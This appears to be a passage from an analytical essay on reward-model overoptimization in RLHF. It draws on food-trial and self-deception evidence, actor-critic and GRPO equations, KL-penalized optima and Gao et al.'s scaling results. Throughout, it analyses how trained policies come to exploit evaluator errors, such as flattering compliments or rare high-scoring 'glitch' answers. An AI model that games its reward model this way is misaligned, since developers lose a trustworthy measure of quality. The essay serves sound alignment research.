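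Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, disputes this history. He thinks the banks mostly deceived themselves, since many kept the mortgage securities they had created, and that regulators had given the rating agencies their central role. More generally, he objects that the book offers no objective way to tell manipulating customers from giving them what they want. Cinnabon's customers know that cinnamon rolls aren't health food, and most people walk past the shop. He argues that if markets exploited every weakness, the smartest policy would be to avoid buying anything. He thinks that competition, cultural norms and regulation ensure that mostly decent firms survive. *Phorced to phish* goes further and finds that a market full of phishing can sometimes benefit consumers.

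Kling is right that Akerlof and Shiller don't tell us which markets will go wrong, or how badly. They argue only that a weakness attracts sellers if exploiting it is profitable, and sometimes honest dealing is more profitable. Similarly, in the reward model experiments by Wang and colleagues, a fault grew only where the reward model scored it higher. Those researchers also had a separate and better measure of quality, which Kling finds missing from Akerlof and Shiller's book. To test the market claim on people, we need a similar measure for a product that people choose freely.

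### What happened when people ate ultra-processed food

Calories and body weight can serve as that measure. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, admitted 20 adults with stable weight to a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food.

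The researchers served three meals a day, allowed up to an hour for each, and left snacks out all day. They offered about twice the calories each person needed and told people to eat as much or as little as they wanted. As served, the two diets were closely matched for calories, sugar, sodium, fiber, carbohydrate and fat, though the ultra-processed one had slightly less protein.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet (standard error 106). They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the other. Yet they didn't rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, although a trial with 20 people could have missed a small difference, and they reported no significant difference in hunger or fullness. This makes the trial a better example than Cinnabon, because if people had overeaten because the food was delicious, Kling could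 reply that they got what they wanted.

They also ate about 7 grams more per minute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) mentions that eating fast may lead to overeating because the gut's fullness signals reach the brain too late. To match the fiber in the two diets, the researchers had dissolved supplements in the drinks that came with the ultra-processed meals, and the extra liquid lowered those meals' overall calories per gram. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram than the other diet's food. Hall and colleagues thought this probably contributed to the overeating. They also calculated that people eating extra food to get enough protein could explain at most about half of the difference in intake.

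Later trials have narrowed down why people overeat on ultra-processed diets. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 adults two ultra-processed diets, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that they eat slowly. They matched the diets for palatability, portion size and calories per gram. Participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, so processing alone can't be the cause.

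A second NIH trial varied two other features, calories per gram and the number of "hyperpalatable" foods, meaning foods high in fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrates and salt. Hall described the results for the first half of the participants to CSPI, a nutrition advocacy group. People ate about 1,000 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet high in both than on a minimally processed diet. They didn't overeat when the ultra-processed diet was low in both, even though it contained many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. In October 2025 Hall's team was still analyzing the data.

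The same people seem to have chosen well when the food was unprocessed. According to *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the 2019 trial, people on the unprocessed diet favored components with few calories per gram, mostly fruits and vegetables. Their meals weighed 57% more than the ultra-processed ones but contained fewer calories. Appetite seems to be an adequate guide to some foods but not others, much as a reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and wrong about unusual ones.

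Researchers disagree about how long the failure lasts. In the 2019 trial, people's intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, extrapolate that the difference between the diets would have nearly vanished within two more weeks. That seems too quick to me. In the second week of each diet the difference was still 459 calories, only about 100 less than it must have been in the first week, and at that pace it would have taken another month to close. Forde and colleagues saw no sign of the effect shrinking over two weeks. Still, no trial has followed people on such diets long enough to find out whether their appetite eventually adjusts.

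Results outside the laboratory are weaker. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, delivered food to 55 adults in England, who spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed official nutrition advice. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects to commentators who describe this result as overeating, and points out that a Japanese trial with a much larger effect, 813 extra calories a day, had only nine participants and diets that differed in fiber. According to slides from a National Academies presentation, the results could easily reverse if researchers gave the minimally processed diet more calories per gram than the ultra-processed one.

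An engineered product can get people to eat far more than they need without noticing, and features such as soft texture and concentrated calories seem to be responsible. Whether "processing" itself is the cause matters little for the market comparison. The trials don't show that a company chose these features to make people overeat. Soft food may be easier to make, and drier food keeps longer. Ingredients for the ultra-processed meals cost about $106 a week for 2,000 calories a day, against $151 for the unprocessed ones, so price alone could explain much of their success.

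They also don't show that competition selected these features. The NIH researchers chose the menus, and their participants didn't shop, compare prices or see advertisements, as Rutigliani and colleagues note. Establishing selection would require evidence that products which make people eat more also gain sales. This is plausible, because people who eat more also buy more, but the US figures don't establish it. Rutigliani and colleagues report that between 1980 and 2016 obesity rose from about 12% of the population to almost 35%, while the share of highly processed food in the diet stayed within about 4% of its 1988 level. Companies may have changed their recipes, which such figures wouldn't reflect. Researchers can observe selection more directly in language models trained to win over simulated audiences.

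### Whether people choose to fool themselves

The person comparison leads to a different prediction. Someone who cares about the world should refuse a chance to feel successful without being successful. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you whatever experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank, believing everything was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and in a survey Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% did.

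Some of this refusal comes from attachment to a familiar life. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine they had been living in such a machine all along because of a mix-up, and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% preferred to stay. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% did. Even when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only half wanted to leave. The groups were small, but if people cared about reality above everything else, far more of them should have chosen to leave.

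Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that the method also matters. About three in ten of their respondents would enter the experience machine, roughly half would take a pill for similarly pleasant experiences, and nearly nine in ten would take a pill that made them function better. People seem more willing to alter their own minds when it helps them deal with the world. The questions were hypothetical, though, and they don't quite test what Turner describes. Someone may enter the machine because they value pleasant experiences and know it provides them, whereas the second Bill, who studies how to delude himself about his stolen diamonds, wants to believe something false.

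Commitment devices are better evidence because people put their own money at stake. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a six-month savings account. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their deposits back, and the rest lost the money to charity. Eleven percent of those offered the account signed up. After six months, smokers who had been offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who hadn't, and the effect persisted in a surprise test after a year. Frank Schilbach offered rickshaw drivers in Chennai a choice between payments for arriving sober and payments with no conditions. Over a third chose the sobriety payments even when the unconditional ones were larger.

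These people expected their judgment to get worse and acted while it was still good. Turner thinks a reflective agent would do the same with a line of thought that it expects to mislead it. But about nine in ten smokers turned the offer down. Some may not have wanted to quit, and others may have doubted that they could. The evidence shows that people can protect their judgment from themselves, not that they usually do.

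Experiments on motivated reasoning show people distorting their own judgment. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had students hold an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could. The students then exercised, and the researchers told some of them that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. On the second try, most students shifted in whichever direction supposedly indicated a long life, though this could change only the test result and not their health. Only nine of 38 admitted trying to shift their result, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

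This is a mild case of grader-optimization in people who surely wanted to live long lives. Other studies show that it can affect important decisions. Emily Oster and colleagues studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited condition that a genetic test can predict with near certainty. Few took the test before they had symptoms, and untested people made plans, such as when to retire, as though they were healthy. Florian Zimmermann gave people feedback on an intelligence test. Bad news lowered their opinion of themselves at first, but the effect faded as they forgot the feedback, while the effect of good news lasted. They remembered the feedback more accurately when he paid them to.

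Turner expects sufficiently intelligent agents to outgrow this kind of self-deception, but the human evidence isn't encouraging. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a table of made-up data to interpret. People who were better with numbers did better when the data concerned a skin cream. When the same data concerned gun control, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most polarized. Attempts to replicate the result have been mixed, but it gives us at least a reason to doubt that skill at reasoning keeps people from being swayed by the answer they want.

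Drugs are the most direct example of people acting on their own reward systems. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 316 million people used a drug other than alcohol or tobacco in 2023, about 6% of those aged 15 to 64. Most of them know roughly what the drug does and take it for that reason. Many people who have never tried heroin know it would feel wonderful but avoid it because they expect it to ruin things they care about.

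A medical case from 1986 shows both attitudes in one person. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's brain to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also gave her erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded that access back.

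### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai argued that people can go wrong without a drug or a dishonest seller. An agent that excluded the dangerous parts of its search, as Turner proposed, would still choose the best-looking plan that remained, and that plan could fool it. People already search in this limited way, yet they regularly invent or join cults and strange ideologies.

Turner replied that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work goes into deciding what to think about. He agreed there is some risk but wanted to know how large it is. In most of Dai's examples, he said, someone else had been optimizing the ideas to win over victims. If that is right, the cults are evidence about markets rather than about people's private reasoning.

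Dai thought that many strange religions and philosophies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. He suggested reading about Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 believing they would board a spacecraft. Turner partly agreed, and said he now believed dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed. He didn't think Dai's point affected his case against agents that want high ratings.

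Dai also pointed out that funders in the effective altruism movement review many proposals, some from people trying to game the process. Nobody considers this hopeless, and the funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that they should, because the world already contains people who want money and status, but argued that someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with agents whose goal is to impress the funders.

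Many of Dai's examples seem to me to involve both processes. A founder may arrive at a doctrine sincerely. Followers then choose among many doctrines, and the ones that best suit their weaknesses spread. Turner had said much the same about major religions. But selection by followers doesn't explain the founder's own mistake, which is what counts against comparing the policy to a person.

A supporter of Turner's view argued that humans are an existence proof that an AI can be safe without perfectly robust values. Human values aren't robust to every possible input, but people get by because they don't search for the inputs that would mislead them most. The commenter saw ChatGPT as similar, because users have found many prompts that make it misbehave, but it doesn't try to steer itself toward them. The commenter also imagined a genie that writes a 30,000-word book optimized to convince you that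 it contains the solution to AI alignment. The book would probably persuade you, even though it probably wouldn't contain the solution.

The genie shows where the existence proof fails. People get by when they compare a few options and nobody is searching hard for their errors. The food trials suggest what happens when products exploit a weakness people don't notice. Dai saw humans as an existence proof of the opposite claim, since they are agents of the kind Turner describes and are unsafe partly because of thoughts they generate themselves. Dai added that an AI as capable as human society might have to search as much as the whole society does, possibly among ideas more dangerous than any people have encountered. Dai would rather work out what correct reasoning is, so that an AI could consider any idea safely or at least know which ones to avoid.

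The two existence proofs are compatible. Humans show that an agent can have fragile values and usually act on them sensibly, but sometimes make disastrous mistakes on its own. We don't know how the frequency of these mistakes changes as an agent becomes more capable.

### What carries over to a reward model

Consumers have defenses that a fixed reward model lacks. They learn, though often late. Investors stopped trusting overrated mortgage securities only after enormous losses. Consumers can also leave, but they make that decision with the same judgment that sellers exploit. In the English food trial, ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. Participants lost more weight on the minimally processed diet but had rated its flavors lower. Laws and norms help because they don't depend on each buyer noticing the problem, and they are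 a large part of Kling's explanation for why most markets work.

Customers can complain or stop buying, but a fixed reward model has to score every answer it receives, so any protection has to come from the developers. The market comparison may therefore understate the danger. One advantage of a fixed reward model is that any error the developers find will still be there when they test for it again.

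The defenses people use against their own poor judgment, which support the comparison to a person, are even harder to transfer to a reward model. The smokers in the Philippines risked their savings because they would suffer if their judgment failed. A reward model isn't harmed when it overrates an answer, so it has no such incentive to check its scores.

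## What the training equations say about pressure on the evaluator

A reward model doesn't check its own scores, so the damage its errors do depends on how training uses those scores. Actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the "actor") with help from a learned critic, differ in how they use the critic's estimates. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, covers two of these methods, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), in the same part of the book. PPO uses its critic to judge whether a result was better than expected, while SAC adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. A mistaken critic therefore mostly slows PPO down, but it can lead SAC to the wrong behavior.

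### The critic as a forecast

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise or lower the probability of answers that the policy actually wrote. For a prompt $x$, the average update points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in those weights that most increases the probability of answer $y$. The baseline $b(x)$ is the critic's forecast of the score. The advantage is the score minus this forecast. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

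The forecast can be badly wrong without affecting the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising some means lowering others, and the changes cancel:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

Since $b(x)$ is the same for every answer, it multiplies a sum that equals zero.

Suppose the assistant compliments the business plan in a quarter of its answers, a compliment adds 0.2 to the score, and a single weight controls the log-odds of a compliment. The average update to that weight is $0.25\times0.75\times0.2=0.0375$, which makes compliments more likely. With an accurate critic, a complimentary answer changes the weight by +0.11 and a plain answer by +0.01. With a critic that forecasts scores five points too high, the changes are −3.64 and +1.26, but their average, weighted by how often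 each answer occurs, is still 0.0375.

A bad critic slows learning. With the accurate critic, the random error in the average shrinks to the size of the signal after one or two answers, compared with about 3,200 answers with the bad critic. In a toy problem from Clawdemy's course page *Summary*, the best baseline reduces the variance of the updates from 0.0625 to zero.

In this basic setup, the policy can't gain from the critic's mistakes. The pressure falls on the reward model, because its 0.2 bonus for compliments directly affects the average update.

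Many systems don't wait for the final score, though. They judge each token (a word or piece of a word) partly by the critic's forecast just after it, a shortcut known as bootstrapping. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, $V$ is the critic's forecast and $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that step. The later forecast depends on which token the policy just wrote, so its errors no longer cancel. If the critic is 0.5 too optimistic after an opening compliment, this update favors the compliment by 0.5 even if the reward model gives nothing for it. As Clawdemy notes, bias enters only with bootstrapping.

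PPO usually blends short and long forecasts using a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, it uses the real score instead of the critic's later forecasts. At lower values, the critic's error $k$ tokens later has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, ignoring discounting. At $\lambda=0.95$, an error that affects only the next forecast contributes 5% of its size, while one that persists for 100 tokens contributes over 99%. A critic that stays wrong through a long answer can therefore distort training.

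But the critic keeps learning from finished answers. If compliments keep receiving less reward than the critic predicts, its predictions fall, and the policy loses any benefit it got from the overestimate.

### Following the critic's slope

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) uses its critic more directly. Researchers developed it for continuous actions, such as how far a robot should turn its wheels. In a situation $s$, the policy outputs an action $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$. The update for that situation is

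$$\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}$$

The second factor is the slope of the critic's estimate, which is how much the estimate changes when the action changes slightly. Training moves the policy's actions in the direction that raises the estimate, whether or not the real reward also rises.

For example, suppose the true reward for steering by an amount $a$ is $-(a-0.3)^2$, so the best choice is 0.3. The critic has learned this function correctly except for an extra term, $0.2a$. A policy trained to maximize the critic's estimate settles at 0.4, where the estimated reward is 0.07 but the true reward is −0.01. A policy-gradient method that used the critic's estimate only as a baseline would still move the policy toward 0.3.

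The policy tends to find overestimates even when the critic's errors average zero, for the same reason that picking the best-scored of many plans favors overrated ones. Suppose two actions are equally good, and an independent coin flip for each decides whether the critic's error is +1 or −1. A policy that takes the higher-rated action gets an error of +1 unless both errors are −1, so its average error is +0.5.

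Bootstrapping then compounds the overestimate. The critic learns an action's value from the immediate reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next action, which the policy chose because the critic rated it highly. If the discount factor is 0.9 per step and each choice adds 0.5 to the overestimate, the total grows toward 4.5, because $0.9\times(4.5+0.5)=4.5$.

In 2018 Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger introduced TD3 to reduce this overestimation. TD3 trains two critics, using the lower of their estimates for the next action. In the coin-flip example, if the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, the average error changes from +0.5 to −0.25. An underestimate does less harm because the policy doesn't learn to favor actions that the critics underrate. TD3 also updates the policy less often than the critics, so their estimates can become more accurate before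 the policy changes. It also adds a little noise to the next action when computing the critics' training targets, which reduces the effect of narrow spikes in their estimates.

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) relates actor-critic methods to a well-known way of generating images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Both kinds of system optimize one model $x$ with respect to the optimum of another:

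$$x^*=\arg\min_x F\big(x,y^*(x)\big),\qquad y^*(x)=\arg\min_y f(x,y)$$

The best evaluator $y^*(x)$ depends on the current behavior of the policy or generator. When the policy starts exploiting an error, the evaluator can retrain on the new behavior. RLHF with a fixed reward model removes this dependence because $y$ stays as it was when training began.

RLHF for language models also normally can't follow the slope of the evaluator's score directly to the evaluator's errors, as DDPG can, because a word has no slightly larger or smaller version. The policy has to write a whole answer to get a score, so the market comparison fits RLHF better than DDPG. A bakery has to put a new roll on sale to find out whether people buy it, whereas DDPG is more like a bakery that can calculate how a pinch more sugar would change sales before it bakes anything.

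### Training without a critic

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic, so the reward model takes all of the pressure. It computes each answer's advantage from the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of a group of answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the reward model's small errors. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the reward model gives two of them a bonus of 0.2 for containing a compliment. Those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, a gap of 2.3. A bonus of 0.02 or 20 would produce the same gap.

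The effect is smaller when the answers also differ in quality. If half the answers catch the revenue mistake and score two points more for it, and one answer in each half contains a compliment, the compliment makes a difference of only 0.2 in the advantage. Once the policy catches the mistake every time, that variation disappears and the difference returns to 2.3. The reward model's minor biases can therefore matter most after the policy has learned the main task. RLOO subtracts an average without dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify small bonuses in this way.

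### Where training with a KL penalty ends up

These update rules differ in how they get to their destination, but a developer can use any of them to seek a high score minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt, with $\tau$ as the weight of the penalty (many papers write $\beta$), there is an exact formula for the best policy. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

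$$r(y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\tau\log Z$$

If we substitute this for the score in the training objective, the terms involving the starting model cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\tau\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the last KL term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

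A small score difference can have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. At $\tau=0.05$, the 0.2 bonus for compliments multiplies their odds by $e^4$, or about 55. An assistant that complimented a quarter of business plans before training would compliment about 95% of them afterward.

To see how this can go wrong, consider a prompt with three possible answers. The poor answer has a score of 0 and a true value of 0, and the good answer has a score of 2 and a true value of 1. The third is a glitch, a strange answer that the reward model scores at 6 though it is worth nothing. The starting model gives these answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. As the penalty weakens, the optimum changes as follows:

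| Penalty weight τ | Poor | Good | Glitch | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 26.6% | 72.3% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 85.4% | 5.4 | 0.14 |

True value peaks at about 0.81, near $\tau=1.09$. Beyond that point, over-optimization lowers true value while the mean score keeps rising. Developers can't detect this from the mean score unless they know that an honest answer can't score more than 2.

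The good answer starts out 499 times as common as the glitch, but the glitch scores four points higher. The glitch overtakes the good answer when $e^{4/\tau}$ exceeds 499, which happens once $\tau$ falls below about 0.64. Capping all scores at 3 would reduce the glitch to 1.4% of answers at $\tau=0.5$ and give a mean true value of 0.97, but at $\tau=0.25$ the glitch's share would rise to about 10%.

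Evaluator errors don't always cause this kind of collapse. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The optimum then raises the average true value by $\sigma_v^2/\tau$ and the average error by $\sigma_e^2/\tau$. Part of the gain in score is just error, but true value keeps rising as the penalty weakens. True value collapses in the table because the error there is both rare and enormous, like Turner's blackboard scribbles. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of error real reward models make.

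In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) also describes RLHF as exponential tilting. Gans concludes that RLHF improves welfare when the objective is stable and matches what people want, but can amplify the error when the learned reward diverges from true quality. Even an accurate reward model can impose what Gans calls a capability tax, because a policy concentrated on one fixed balance of goals is less useful to people who want a different balance or to developers who later change their minds.

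### Answers that training never samples

The formula describes where training would end up if it could take every possible answer into account. In practice, a policy-gradient method learns only from the answers the policy generates. A hundred draws from the starting model would include the glitch at least once with probability $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, and a thousand draws would with probability 63%.

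At $\tau=0.5$, a policy that never came across the glitch would settle on the good answer about 98% of the time, compared with 14% in the table. Two runs with the same reward model and penalty could therefore end very differently, depending on whether each happened to find the glitch.

If the glitch does appear, it has a large influence on the next update. Suppose a GRPO group of eight contains four good and four poor answers. The good ones each get an advantage of 1. If the glitch replaces one of them, it gets an advantage of 2.3 and the advantage of each remaining good answer falls to 0.26, so the update favors the glitch far more than it favors the good answers.

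A larger training run is less likely to avoid a rare error by luck. In a run of about 307,000 answers, like those by Wang and colleagues, an error that affected one answer in a thousand, whatever the prompt, would appear about 300 times if its frequency didn't change during training. An error that affected one answer in a million would still have a 26% chance of appearing at least once.

The frequencies also change as training proceeds. Suppose an answer gets an absurdly high score only if it contains three unusual features, each of which appears independently in 1% of the starting model's answers. All three would appear together in one answer in a million. But if each feature earns a little extra reward by itself, training makes all of them more common, and the combination stops being rare. If the features earn nothing separately, the model has to produce the combination by chance before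 training can reinforce it.

Akerlof and Shiller expected someone to come up with Cinnabon's idea eventually, but how long that takes in a market depends on how often companies try something similar and whether they profit from a partial version of it.

When the objective may change, Gans recommends keeping preferences out of training and applying them afterwards. This would let developers replace a faulty reward model without retraining the policy, but it wouldn't remove the pressure on the evaluator. A program that drew 1,000 answers from the untrained model in the table and kept the highest-scoring one would still return the glitch 63% of the time.

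### The argument over ActorCriticBot

Two commenters on an alignment forum, one who supported Turner's view of value-driven agents and one who was skeptical of it, debated whether an AI's values must withstand adversarial inputs. Much of their disagreement concerned update rules, and they named some designs to avoid misunderstanding each other. PolicyGradientBot learns directly from rewards, and ActorCriticBot has a critic whose gradients flow into the actor.

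The skeptic argued that these gradients carry a lot of information, so ActorCriticBot can learn from fewer examples, but that some of the information reflects the critic's weaknesses. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, for example, training pushes the actor harder toward actions that obtain them. If the agent later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting its diamonds. It can do this without knowing anything about the critic, because training has already made it seek blue things.

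Turner's supporter replied that the critic shapes the actor without becoming the actor's goal, much as Turner had argued about reward. If an agent never counterfeited money during training, it never received the critic's feedback on counterfeiting, so a high rating for it could not have influenced the actor.

The equations for DDPG support the skeptic. The critic's tendency to score blue higher affects each update through the slope of its score, which depends on actions near the one the actor took, including actions the actor has never tried. The supporter's argument that untried behavior gets no feedback therefore needs an exception for small variations on what the actor already does.

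In PPO, a critic that overvalues blue would not change the average update, apart from the bias introduced by bootstrapping. The example works again if the reward model overvalues blue, but then PolicyGradientBot has the same problem, because it learns from the same reward. The skeptic had acknowledged that PolicyGradientBot could go wrong too, but considered pure policy gradients too noisy to produce impressive agents. Since then, GRPO and RLOO have trained language models without a critic, so noise hasn't been the obstacle the skeptic expected.

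The equations are little help in predicting whether the agent will pick up the paint, because they describe how training changes behavior in the situations it covers, and the paint is a new situation. The skeptic thought a capable agent would extend its interest in blue, just as someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that future technology can upload their minds to a computer, though nothing in evolution rewarded that idea. The supporter accepted that a smart agent could come up with such plans but saw no reason for it to prefer them, since training had strengthened the agent's interest in the ordinary ways of getting diamonds.

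The skeptic then asked why the errors would cancel. The actor copies the critic imperfectly, and the critic copies human wishes imperfectly, so the actor would have to be wrong in just the right places to avoid every bad plan. The supporter doesn't need perfect cancellation, though, because it would be enough if the actor rarely proposed the plans that the critic overrates most. The sampling figures make this plausible for small searches and less plausible for large ones.

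The skeptic and the supporter also disagreed about what happens when people correct the critic. The skeptic imagined an agent that finds an exploit about every 100 training steps. People mark the result as bad, and within 50 steps the critic stops overrating it. By then the habit of trying strange tricks has earned some reinforcement, and the correction changes only the critic. The supporter thought the habit would still weaken, because ordinary diamond-making is reinforced all the time. If a policy-gradient method trains the policy on the real score, the bad mark also reaches the policy, as a negative advantage. The skeptic's scenario requires a policy that learns from the critic's estimates instead.

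They did agree that an agent is optimizing for its critic's output if it uses a model of the world to search through possible futures and takes the action the critic rates highest. Such an agent can exploit the critic's errors every time it makes a decision, even after training has ended.

### Sampling from a model and maximizing a score

A related dispute was whether an agent can avoid maximizing by sampling from a model of sensible plans. One commenter thought many people wrongly equate sampling from a model conditioned on some property, such as being a good plan, with searching for the input that gets the highest score. The two procedures use different code and produce different kinds of output.

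Another commenter replied that sampling amounts to maximizing with a cost for departing from the model. If $M$ is the original distribution and $u$ is a score, the distribution $\Pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\Pi[u]-\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,M)$$

is proportional to $M e^u$. This is the optimum of KL-penalized training with $\tau=1$.

The equivalence has limits, as a counterexample about essays showed. If a language model such as GPT-3 writes a 600-token essay in praise of a company by sampling one token at a time, the result is usually reasonable. If a program instead searches for the single most probable 600-token essay, it may find the word "good" repeated 600 times. If each token of an ordinary essay has a probability of about one in ten, any particular ordinary essay has a probability of about $10^{-600}$. A repetitive loop might have a one-in-a-billion chance of starting, but if each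 repetition has a 99% chance of leading to another, the whole loop has a probability of about $2\times10^{-12}$. The loop is by far the most probable single essay, but almost nobody sampling from the model would ever see it.

The commenters settled most of this by pointing out that the sampling distribution maximizes a quantity, while a single sample doesn't. KL-penalized training maximizes over distributions, so the policies in the table keep giving a mixture of answers. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the mixture narrows to the highest-scoring answer and the difference disappears.

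Conditioning isn't inherently safe either. In the three-answer example, conditioning the starting model on a score of at least 2 leaves 99.8% good answers and 0.2% glitches, which is better than any row of the table, but raising the threshold to 5 leaves only glitches. One commenter similarly said that the interesting effects come from conditioning on something extremely improbable.

The safer version resembles quantilization, which samples at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of a model's answers. Quantilization can't make any answer more than $1/q$ times as common as before. If $q$ is one half, the glitch goes from 0.1% to at most 0.2%, however high its score. KL-penalized training at $\tau=0.5$ makes it 854 times as common. Quantilization also limits the benefits, because an excellent answer that the starting model almost never gives will remain rare.

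Two predictions about image generation offer a comparison outside language. DaemonicSigil, in *All of DaemonicSigil's Comments + Replies*, predicted that the image a GAN's discriminator rates as most face-like would look at least as weird and inhuman as the psychedelic pictures neural networks can produce, but hadn't tested this. Turner's supporter predicted that if a program instead samples 10,000 images from a good generator and keeps the five that a face classifier scores highest, those five will still be pictures of faces, because the generator almost never produces the patterns that fool the classifier.

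This protection depends on how much selection is applied and how rare the classifier's errors are. Picking the best of 10,000 images applies about 13 bits of selection, enough to find something with a probability of one in 10,000. That is safe if fooling the classifier takes 30 bits of selection, which corresponds to about one image in a billion. The glitch in the three-answer example takes only 10 bits, or about one in 1,000, so 13 bits is enough to find it.

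Both also accepted that the protection would vanish for a design they called ThermodynamicBot. It chooses among possible futures with probability proportional to $e^{U/T}$, where $U$ is its score for a future and $T$ corresponds to $\tau$. This is the KL-penalized formula with a starting model that gives every future the same probability. If the three answers had started out equally likely, the glitch would make up 98% of answers at $\tau=1$, compared with less than 9% under the original starting model.

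## Experiments on whether training finds the reward model's errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested whether reward models make the kind of errors that cause training to do harm once it is strong enough. Paying people to judge the huge number of answers involved would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

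The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce that fall, so some of the errors must lack at least one of those properties. Gao and colleagues suspect the main cause is that optimized answers stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

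### How quickly true quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between them. With the gold score starting at zero, the curves that fit best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

for best-of-n selection and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

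for reinforcement learning. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement early on and $\beta$ is how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

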